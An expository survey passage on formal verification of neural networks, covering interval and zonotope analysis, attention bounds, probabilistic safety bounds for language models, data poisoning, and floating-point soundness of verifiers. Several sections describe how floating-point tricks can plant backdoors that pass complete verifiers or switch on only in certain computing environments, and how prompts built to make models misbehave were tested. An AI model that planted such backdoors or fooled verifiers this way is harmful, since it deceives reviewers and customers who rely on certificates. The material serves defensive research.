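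Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved two results that seem to conflict with this. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, their labels alternate between −1 and 1, and the radius α can be any value with 0 < α ≤ 1. The network has to output the exact label at each point, and interval analysis has to prove that the output keeps the right sign within distance α. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = 0.5. A ReLU that switches on to make the output turn stays on for all points further along, so other ReLUs have to cancel its effect. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation, so the errors add up.

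The other result covers networks of any depth and needs only three points: −2 and 2 with label −1, and 0 with label 1. No ReLU network allows interval analysis to prove the right sign around these points for every radius below 1. A small example shows why this is compatible with the approximation theorem. The network

1 − k × ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k × ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k)

is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it classifies correctly at every radius below 1. Around 0, both ReLUs can be active within the interval, though never for the same x. Interval analysis subtracts both, so its proof works only for radii below 1 − 1/(2k). With k = 1 the limit is 0.5, with k = 10 it is 0.95, and with k = 100 it is 0.995. For any radius below 1 some network works, but no single network works for all of them.

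The result for one hidden layer doesn't conflict with the approximation theorem either, because that theorem allows deeper networks. Mirman and colleagues suggest that the limits they proved help explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. But benchmarks fix one radius in advance, and the networks in the table above have more than one hidden layer, so neither result rules out much higher certified accuracy. The obstacle may instead be the size of the networks or the difficulty of training them.

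### Is the guarantee worth the lost accuracy?

Melis and colleagues report results for both the teacher and the certified network on CIFAR-10, which show what the guarantee costs:

| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
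| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The certified network is less accurate than its teacher even under attack, but its robustness is known more precisely. The share of test images it classifies correctly under every change of up to 2/255 is between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the teacher, the attack gives an upper limit of 72.41%, but the proven lower limit is close to zero, so a stronger attack might succeed much more often.

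The certified network is a poor choice for ordinary photo classification. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is above 95%, so the certified network makes about four times as many mistakes on unaltered images at 2/255 and about nine times as many at 8/255. Using it makes sense only if a mistake caused by a small, deliberate change is far more harmful than an ordinary one. The loss of accuracy is much smaller for handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, AD-CERT loses 0.58 points of standard accuracy compared with its teacher and reaches a certified accuracy of 93.98%.

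## Analysing recurrent networks, controllers and language models

The networks in the last three sections apply a fixed sequence of layers once. Other networks repeat a layer until its output settles, or run indefinitely in a control loop, so the analysis must again cover every iteration. Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and a language model also picks its words at random.

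### Networks that compute a fixpoint

A *deep equilibrium model* applies the same layer repeatedly until the output stops changing, and computes the class scores from the resulting fixpoint. A model with one neuron might solve

z = 0.5 ReLU(z) + x, with x between 0 and 1.

Here z = 2x, so the solutions fill [0, 2]. An analyser can bound them without solving the equation. If z is in [0, 2.2], one step gives a value in [0, 2.1], so an iteration that starts in [0, 2.2] stays there. Each step also at least halves the distance between any two iterations with the same x, so they all converge to the same solution. The interval [0, 2.1] therefore contains every solution. Another step gives [0, 2.05], and further steps approach [0, 2].

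*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) proved that this works for any iteration guaranteed to converge to a unique fixpoint. Ordinary loop analysis must also cover all the intermediate states. Suppose x is between 0.9 and 1 and the program starts at z = 0. The reachable values then run from 0 almost to 2. But the interval [1.7, 2.1] maps into [1.75, 2.05], which proves that the final z is at least 1.5, even though the first few values are smaller.

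The argument fails without the guarantee of convergence. For example, the equation z = ReLU(2z − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1. The interval [0, 0.5] maps to the single point 0, so it passes the containment test but misses the solution 1. Müller and colleagues therefore used a kind of equilibrium model whose weight matrix has a form that ensures a unique fixpoint.

In their two-neuron example, the final score is 0.0385, and a positive score means class 1. For all inputs within 0.05 of the original, ordinary loop analysis with zonotopes gives a range that includes 0, while their method proves that the score stays positive.

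Testing exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so the tool Craft uses a sound approximation. It regularly merges noise symbols until there are as many as there are neurons, and keeps a separate error term for each neuron. The test then takes time cubic in the number of neurons. Craft was about 100 times as fast as earlier verifiers for these models, handled models about ten times as large, and achieved 25% higher certified accuracy.

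### Recurrent networks over unlimited time

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence and updates a hidden state at every step. For a sequence of 20 steps, an analyser can copy the layer 20 times and treat the result as a feedforward network. If the network runs indefinitely, the analyser needs an inductive invariant instead.

Suppose the hidden state h starts at 0 and is updated by h := 0.5 ReLU(h) + x, with a new input x between 0 and 1 at each step. The same arithmetic shows that h always stays in [0, 2.2], but now the interval must contain the starting state, and h need not converge because the input keeps changing. If h started at 5, the invariant would be false, but the statement about fixpoints would still be true.

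Yuval Jacoby, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz proposed in 2020 to infer such invariants automatically and use them to reduce the problem to verifying a network without loops. No method can always succeed if arithmetic is exact, because a recurrent ReLU network can simulate a program with counters. If a counter holds the natural number c, ReLU(1 − c) is 1 when c = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the network can test whether the counter is zero. If s and t are each 0 or 1, ReLU(s + t − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the network can change a counter only when it has reached a certain instruction and the test has succeeded. Reachability is undecidable for counter programs, so it is also undecidable for these networks.

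### Controllers in a loop with a physical system

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, at regular intervals and sends back a command each time. For each interval, the analyser first bounds the commands that the network can give for the current set of states, then bounds the states that the system can reach before the next reading.

Suppose the system follows x := x + u and the network computes

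u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x),

which equals −0.5x. The deviation x therefore halves at every tick. If x starts in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic finds the exact range of u, which is [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding this to x gives [−1.5, 1.5], because the intervals don't record that the command opposes the deviation. DeepZ's ReLU transformer gives u = −0.5x plus an error of at most a quarter of the current bound on |x|, so the new bound is three quarters of the old one.

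| Bound on the size of x | After 1 tick | After 5 ticks | After 10 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Zonotopes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Intervals | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |

If each tick multiplies the existing uncertainty by a and the analysis adds a new error e, the bound follows r := ar + e. It settles at e/(1 − a) if a is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. The uncertainty therefore stays bounded in a stable system, provided the analyser tracks how the command depends on the state.

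Real systems follow differential equations between control steps, which the analysis must also approximate. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) tested several tools on six benchmarks, but left the tool Sherlock out of the accuracy comparison because its bounds loosened quickly as the number of control steps grew. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) used a pendulum whose controller has just two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. It notes that splitting the initial region may require a great many pieces, especially if the system has many state variables.

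Much recent work avoids the accumulation by checking a single tick. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, a non-negative quantity that falls at every tick until the system is close to its target, much as a ranking function falls at every iteration of a loop. In the example, |x| is such a function. The verifier then only has to prove that one application of the network and the dynamics lowers this function's value for every state in a region that the system can't leave. The controller-stability problems that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved completely in the 2026 competition are of this kind, though the networks were tiny.

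### Bounding attention

A transformer represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Attention* updates each word using information from the others. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each embedding. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query by every word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per word. The *softmax* function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Attention then multiplies each word's value by its weight and outputs the sum.

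The first difficulty is the product of a query entry q and a key entry k. Suppose q is between q₁ and q₂ and k is between k₁ and k₂. Neither q − q₁ nor k₂ − k can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives

qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂.

The inequality (q₂ − q)(k − k₁) ≥ 0 gives a second upper bound on qk. If both entries lie in [−1, 1], the first bound is 1 + q − k and the second is 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first bound is 3 and the second is exact. The two values are swapped at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is also −1.

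Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, who published the standard linear bounds for transformers in 2020, always used the first. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two. The smaller of two bounds A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing the ReLU with its linear lower bound α(A − B) gives (1 − α)A + αB, which is linear and sound for every α between 0 and 1. The verifier can then optimise α by gradient methods, as α-CROWN does.

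Softmax causes a different loss of precision. With two scores s₁ and s₂ in [−1, 1], the first weight is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). The difference of the scores is between −2 and 2, so each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both words have the value 10, the output is always 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6 because it treats the weights as independent, although they sum to 1. Writing the output as v₂ + w₁(v₁ − v₂), where w₁ is the first weight and v₁ and v₂ are the values, builds in this constraint and gives exactly 10.

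One can also bound how much the attention weights change, rather than their values. If the scores move by some Euclidean distance, the weights move by at most half that distance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this bound to construct attention networks with a known certificate. It proves that the highest score for each word stays the highest, bounds the total change in the attention output, and chooses a classification margin large enough that this change cannot alter the classification.

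Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight of the models had one, two, three or six layers and a hidden size of 512, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the verifier looked for the largest distance one word's embedding could move without changing the answer. The certified distance was up to 3.6 times as large as with the earlier bounds on six-layer models, and up to 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. There was little difference on one-layer models. The certificate covers replacing the word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within the certified distance, and it doesn't cover changing two words at once.

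Models that generate text are much larger. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analysed parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to check a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for understanding such models. It reconstructs the numbers inside a layer from a short list of active features with readable labels. They used zonotopes to bound its reconstruction error when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. The error grew in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with the bound in its loss reduced the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived the synonym replacements. The cause may be GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

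Each of these proofs covers only a single layer. Verifiers can't yet propagate a useful region through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sampled inputs, and it may miss states that other rewordings produce. To rule this out, they propose proving that every block of the model maps its region into the next block's region. At layer 6, the region they could handle was still about five times too small.

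### The probability of a bad answer

A verifier can avoid these approximations by fixing the prompt and analysing how likely the model is to give an acceptable answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores these answers as a tree. Each partial answer stands for all its continuations, much as an abstract description stands for many states. Suppose the verifier has so far found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.63 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.22 belongs to partial answers, which may turn out acceptable or unacceptable. The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.63 and 0.85. These bounds hold whenever the verifier stops,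 and further exploration can only tighten them.

BEAVER always extends the most probable beginning first. To reach a tolerance ε, any verifier has to extend every beginning with a probability above ε. A beginning never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so BEAVER extends exactly these beginnings, and no other order needs fewer runs of the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They call a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable answer is below 90%, safe if it is at least 90%, and open if the bounds don't establish either.

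| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. For toxic text, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sums the probabilities of randomly sampled answers, using less than a quarter as many runs of the model.

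They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

A "risky" verdict is strong evidence that more than one in ten of the model's answers to that prompt break the rule. A "safe" verdict covers only one prompt, still allows up to one bad answer in ten, and depends on the program that judges the answers, which for toxic text was itself a neural classifier. The proofs also assume that the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, but many deployed systems change the sampling settings and add their own filters, tools and instructions. Developers can run BEAVER on their own models, but outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through an online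 service.

Answer length is a harder limit. The answers in these tests had at most 32 tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely 32-token answer has a probability of about 0.03, but the most likely 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Examining one long answer therefore leaves almost all the probability unresolved, and the verifier can prove a prompt safe only by examining an enormous number of answers. Proving a prompt risky can be easier, because some violations are complete after a few words.

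In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute only a lower bound on the chance of harm, so their method can't show that a model is safe. They use patterns in the model's internal values to guess which opening words lead to harmful answers, and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. A poor guess makes the bound weaker but never false. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did.

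### Describing average behaviour

*Probabilistic abstract interpretation* also works with probabilities, but it gives up soundness to describe typical behaviour. It replaces α with a linear map A, which groups the probabilities of individual states, and γ with the *Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse* of A, written G, which spreads each group's probability back over its members.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) analyses a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input is a whole number from −3 to 3, with all values equally likely. The analysis describes the inputs by their signs alone. It finds that the output is 0 with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7, and both values are exact.

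The analysis can be badly wrong if the inputs are not uniformly distributed. If x₁ is always −1 and x₂ is always 3, the output is always 2. But the signs (−, +) cover nine pairs, and only three of them have a positive sum, so the analysis gives a positive output a probability of 1/3. Zhang and Wiklicky therefore present the method as a description of the average case, not as a safe bound.

They applied it to a digit classifier with 887,530 parameters by reducing each image to 16 blocks, each dark or bright. This leaves 65,536 patterns, few enough to run the classifier on all of them. A bright top-left corner, for example, made the answer "3" more likely. In a second paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), they represent each cluster of inputs by its centre, but show this only on toy examples.

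### Questions that no verifier can always answer

Local robustness concerns one input of a fixed size, whereas the *satisfiability problem* for a network is to decide whether any input, of any length, makes it answer "yes". *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that this problem is undecidable for transformer encoders as theorists usually define them. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text at once, like the sentiment classifiers above.

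Similar results hold for *graph neural networks*, in which each vertex of a graph repeatedly updates its numbers using the sum of its neighbours' numbers. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) shows that no algorithm can decide whether some graph makes such a classifier output 0. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm solves in general. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, has first words that join to spell the same text as its second words. If a graph can encode a proposed solution and a network can check it, an algorithm that decides whether any graph passes the check would also solve Post's problem.

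Small changes to the network can restore decidability. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) considers ReLU with its output capped at 1, and *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) considers arithmetic with a fixed number of bits.

| Network | Inputs | Is there an input with the answer "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder, usual theoretical definition | Any length | Undecidable |
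| Transformer encoder, fixed-width numbers | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in some settings |
| Graph network with ReLU | Undirected graphs of any size | Undecidable |
| Graph network with capped ReLU, sums over neighbours only | Undirected graphs of any size | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Graph network with fixed-width numbers | Graphs of any size | Decidable, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Graph network with fixed-width numbers | At most N vertices | Decidable, NP-complete |

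Fixed-width numbers limit what the network can track. An 8-bit neuron has only 256 possible values, so it can't count the symbols in an arbitrarily long input. Sälzer and colleagues attribute the decidability of their fixed-width encoders to this kind of limit on attention. A maximum length makes the question decidable for a simpler reason, since there are only finitely many texts to try.

Real transformers have both limits, so the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to them directly. This helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and the best known methods for a NEXPTIME-hard problem can take more than exponential time. In experiments accompanying the fixed-width graph result, a general-purpose model checker took dramatically longer with two vertices than with one. None of these theorems rules out a sound verifier that sometimes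 fails to answer.

### Training as a program

All the proofs so far take the trained weights as given. But an attacker may be able to change the weights by altering the training data, which is known as *data poisoning*. Urban and Miné say that methods targeting training and data preparation are critical but often neglected.

Training is also a program, with the data set as its input and the weights as its output, so an analyser can start from the set of all data sets an attacker could produce and carry it through the training loop. If every resulting model gives the same answer for a given test input, the attack can't change that answer. Samuel Drews, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni did this for decision trees in 2020. Philip Sosnin and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks trained by gradient descent in 2024.

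A model with a single weight w shows the main difficulty. Suppose it learns the average of 1,000 labels between −1 and 1, and each training step performs

w := w − 0.1(w − average).

An attacker who can change ten labels can shift the average by at most 0.02. Rewriting the step as w := 0.9w + 0.1 × average shows that w never moves more than 0.02 from its value without the attack. If the clean model ends at w = 0.3 and its answer depends only on the sign of w, the attack cannot change the answer.

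Interval arithmetic on the original formula treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated, so the uncertainty grows by a tenth at every step instead of shrinking. After 100 steps, the bound on the attacker's influence is about 276 instead of 0.02. A network has many weights that multiply one another, and rewriting the formulas can't remove the problem completely, so the bounds tend to widen as training continues. The proof also assumes that at most ten labels were altered, and that limit has to come from knowledge of how the data was collected.

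## Judging whether a certificate can be believed

A *certificate* is a verifier's result that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region. Before relying on one, a reviewer has to check whether the proof allows for rounding, whether the verifier's code is correct, whether the property is the one that matters, and how much of the final safety claim it supports.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

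Most proofs about networks concern exact real numbers, but networks run in floating point, which rounds the result of almost every operation. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can't represent odd whole numbers. The order of a sum then matters:

(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0

(16777216 − 16777216) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and the processor. The same weights can therefore give slightly different functions on different machines, and a property proved for the exact function may not hold for any of them.

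Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such failures are easy to find. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they took the point in that region where the network came closest to changing its answer and made tiny random changes to it, looking for an image that rounding error would make the network classify differently. They tried 64 images with each of five ways of computing a convolutional layer, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases, despite the proof. The fastest of the five methods also had the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82.

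Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for them. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from CROWN only by designing a network for the purpose. They also warn against proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999, because the rounding errors may exceed this margin.

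Rounding inside the verifier can hide a violation too. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one neuron can reach the value ω − ω + 1. If ω is larger than 2⁵³, a double-precision computer that adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω loses the 1 and gets 0. MIPVerify made this mistake with all three solvers they tried, so it missed a whole range of misclassified inputs. A weight this large looks suspicious, but an attacker can spread it over 50 layers with weights of about 2 each. Zombori and colleagues used this trick to add a *backdoor* to a digit classifier. The classifier passes verification as before, but the attacker can control its answer by brightening the top-left pixel.

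*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later attacks in which the trigger is a feature of the computing environment, such as the order of summation or the precision. A network compromised this way can behave well on the reviewer's machine and badly on the customer's.

Murray's own experiments concern a certifier that comes with a machine-checked proof and computes in exact fractions. It uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the margin between two class scores can change: moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. A prediction is therefore robust within distance ε if

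margin > Lε.

Murray took a digit classifier, added one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses fine detail when it runs. Its test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classifies differently. For a similar CIFAR-10 network, Murray found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

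The same search found no false certificates at these distances for the three networks without the added constants. So rounding is a small risk for ordinary networks like these, but a serious one if the network's supplier has a reason to cheat.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

The standard remedy is *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal digits, for example, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The interval contains both the exact result and the result a machine gets by rounding to the nearest number. If the network may add its terms in a different order, the analysis also needs an allowance that grows with the number and size of the terms.

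A tool can lose this protection when its developers make it faster. Tsao and Talbot note in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyRAT rounds outwards on CPUs, but its GPU version lacks this guarantee because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding. They add that verifiers with sound bounds may lose soundness when they pass the remaining cases to a mixed-integer solver.

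Murray makes the Lipschitz check sound by adding a term:

margin > Lε + E,

where E limits how far rounding can move the margin, both at the given input and anywhere in the region. The table compares the certified accuracy of this method, in per cent, with that of GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, here in two versions.

| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single precision |
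|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly allows for rounding error at every product, and these allowances add up from layer to layer. Its results would be even lower if Murray's set-up accounted for all of the rounding. However, the networks had special training that suits Lipschitz bounds, which probably favours Murray's tool. Murray's single-precision figures also rely on measurements from a double-precision run of the network. Without those measurements, the CIFAR-10 figure drops to 16.96%.

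The numerical precision the network runs in matters more than the choice of tool. When rounding was allowed for, neither tool lost any certificates in double precision, but in half precision they could not certify any image.

Jia and Rinard suggest another remedy, which is to change the network by limiting its weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact sum is a multiple of some number s. If the rounding error is always below s/2, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition. Such networks are harder to train.

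One can also verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, leaves out too many details of the computation to verify that program, so researchers write the network in C and use program verifiers. Murray reports that these tools still solve few problems, even on networks with at most 170,000 parameters.

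### Testing and proving the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary bug, and a competition may not reveal it. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and nobody had a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver.

In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built problems with known answers. They chose an input and a second point in the region around it, then trained a network to misclassify the second point while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept the wrong class's winning margin small, because a large one would make the point easy for attacks to find. Any verifier that reports robustness for this region is wrong. The benchmark contains 206 such points across 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN,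 Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since a verifier that runs out of time on every problem also passes.

Proofs can rule out some mistakes. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, present ProveSound, which checks the abstract transformers of a network verifier. The designer describes them in a small special-purpose language, in which DeepPoly's rules for affine layers and ReLU take about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses an automatic solver to check whether any neuron values satisfy the bounds before a step and violate them afterwards. Symbols stand for the neurons and weights a transformer can refer to, rather than for those of a particular network, so one proof covers networks of any depth. But the proof covers only the mathematical rules, and the libraries people run contain much other code that may not follow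 them.

Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified the code that VERAPAK, a working tool, uses to divide the input region into pieces. If such code dropped a piece, the tool could prove every remaining piece safe and still miss a counterexample. The proof doesn't cover VERAPAK's routines for analysing each piece, which users can replace.

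### Certificates that another program can check

A verifier doesn't have to be correct if it gives reasons that a simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the input. A claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof.

Take the earlier network with y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the claim y ≤ 2.5. In the case where both ReLUs are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy

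y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and y > 2.5.

The proof for this case can be one number, the multiplier 2. Doubling the second constraint gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. For this case, the checker only has to do this arithmetic, however the verifier found the multiplier. It must also check that the cases together cover every possibility.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) sets two conditions for this approach: the checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and it must itself give strong guarantees. Marabou's built-in checker falls short of the second. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make its results wrong as well. Researchers have since built a checker with a formal correctness proof.

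The verifier in Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), *PICID*, writes its proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases but not all, so a user must still run the checker every time.

Proof size is the main practical difficulty, because a proof has to justify every case that the verifier closed. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the final result doesn't need. Its best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but increases the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes verifying a smaller, simplified network instead. The proof then has two parts, one showing that the simplified network satisfies the property and one showing that it over-approximates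 the original.

Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. A checked proof applies only to the formulas someone gave the verifier. If these describe the network in exact arithmetic, the check won't account for rounding in the running network.

A company that wants to prove something about a network without revealing its weights can use a *zero-knowledge proof*. This cryptographic method convinces the recipient that a computation on secret data gave a certain result, and reveals nothing else about the data. Such proofs work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a program has to represent fractions with a fixed number of digits, which loses more precision than floating point does. *Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) points out that earlier systems overlooked this loss, so they could correctly prove that an analysis had been run even though the analysis was unsound.

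Azkaban fixes the fault with interval operations, including division and sums of products, that stay sound in this arithmetic. It produces fairness proofs up to a hundred times as fast as the best earlier system and offers the first zero-knowledge certificates of robustness. The customer still needs some assurance that the company's service runs the weights the proof covers.

### When two tools disagree

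If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the 2026 verification competition puts the burden of proof on the tool reporting the counterexample. The organisers run the network on the proposed input to check whether it violates the property.

In earlier years, they accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, to allow for rounding. But this changes the question, so a proof and a refutation could both be correct. Suppose the network computes y = x, the region is x ≤ 1 and the property is y ≤ 1. The property is true, yet the input x = 1.00001 would have counted as a counterexample.

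Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output violates the property only when an error of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against the other tools. The rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but it doesn't show what the network would do on a different machine.

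A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Guessing "proved" therefore gains points on average if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 16. The penalty discourages careless tool design, but a good score is much weaker evidence than a safety reviewer needs.

### What the property leaves out

Even a flawless proof of local robustness covers only a small region around one input. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, far more than the usual limit of 0.1 or 0.3 per pixel allows, although the digit is still the same. Making the region larger doesn't solve this. At a limit of 0.5, every image's region contains the same uniformly grey picture, so no classifier can give images of two different digits different labels and be robust around both.

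A robustness certificate also doesn't show that the network's answer is correct. A network that labels every traffic light green is perfectly robust, because no change to the input changes its answer. Murray's tool certified 81.62% of the test cases in a particle-physics task, but only 61.97% were both certified and correctly classified, so nearly a fifth had a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

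*Global robustness* compares all pairs of nearby inputs, so it does not depend on which test inputs are chosen. Its simplest form requires any two inputs within a small distance of each other to get the same class. No network that assigns more than one class on a connected input space can satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. Practical definitions therefore also use the network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen class.

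Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two such definitions. The older one requires that no small change alter the class of an input the network is confident about. Their own requires this only if the network is also confident about the changed input. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.9 and a small change turns "walking" with confidence 0.95 into "running" with confidence 0.8. This violates the older definition but not the new one. The new, weaker definition makes sense if a person reviews all low-confidence answers.

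Because the property concerns two runs, analysing each separately loses too much precision. Let x be between 0 and 10, let x′ differ from it by at most 0.1, and let the network double its input. Both outputs range over about [0, 20], so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of about 20. Athavale and colleagues use a third zonotope to track the difference directly. Doubling a difference of at most 0.1 gives at most 0.2, which is the exact bound. Their method handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, whereas the best earlier method reached 15 ReLUs. Their benchmarks include networks that physicists at CERN use to classify particles and networks that wearable devices use to recognise activities. These are far smaller than the image classifiers that local verifiers handle.

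The result also depends on the network's confidence being meaningful. If the network is confidently wrong over a large area, it gives nearby inputs there the same wrong answer, and the property still holds.

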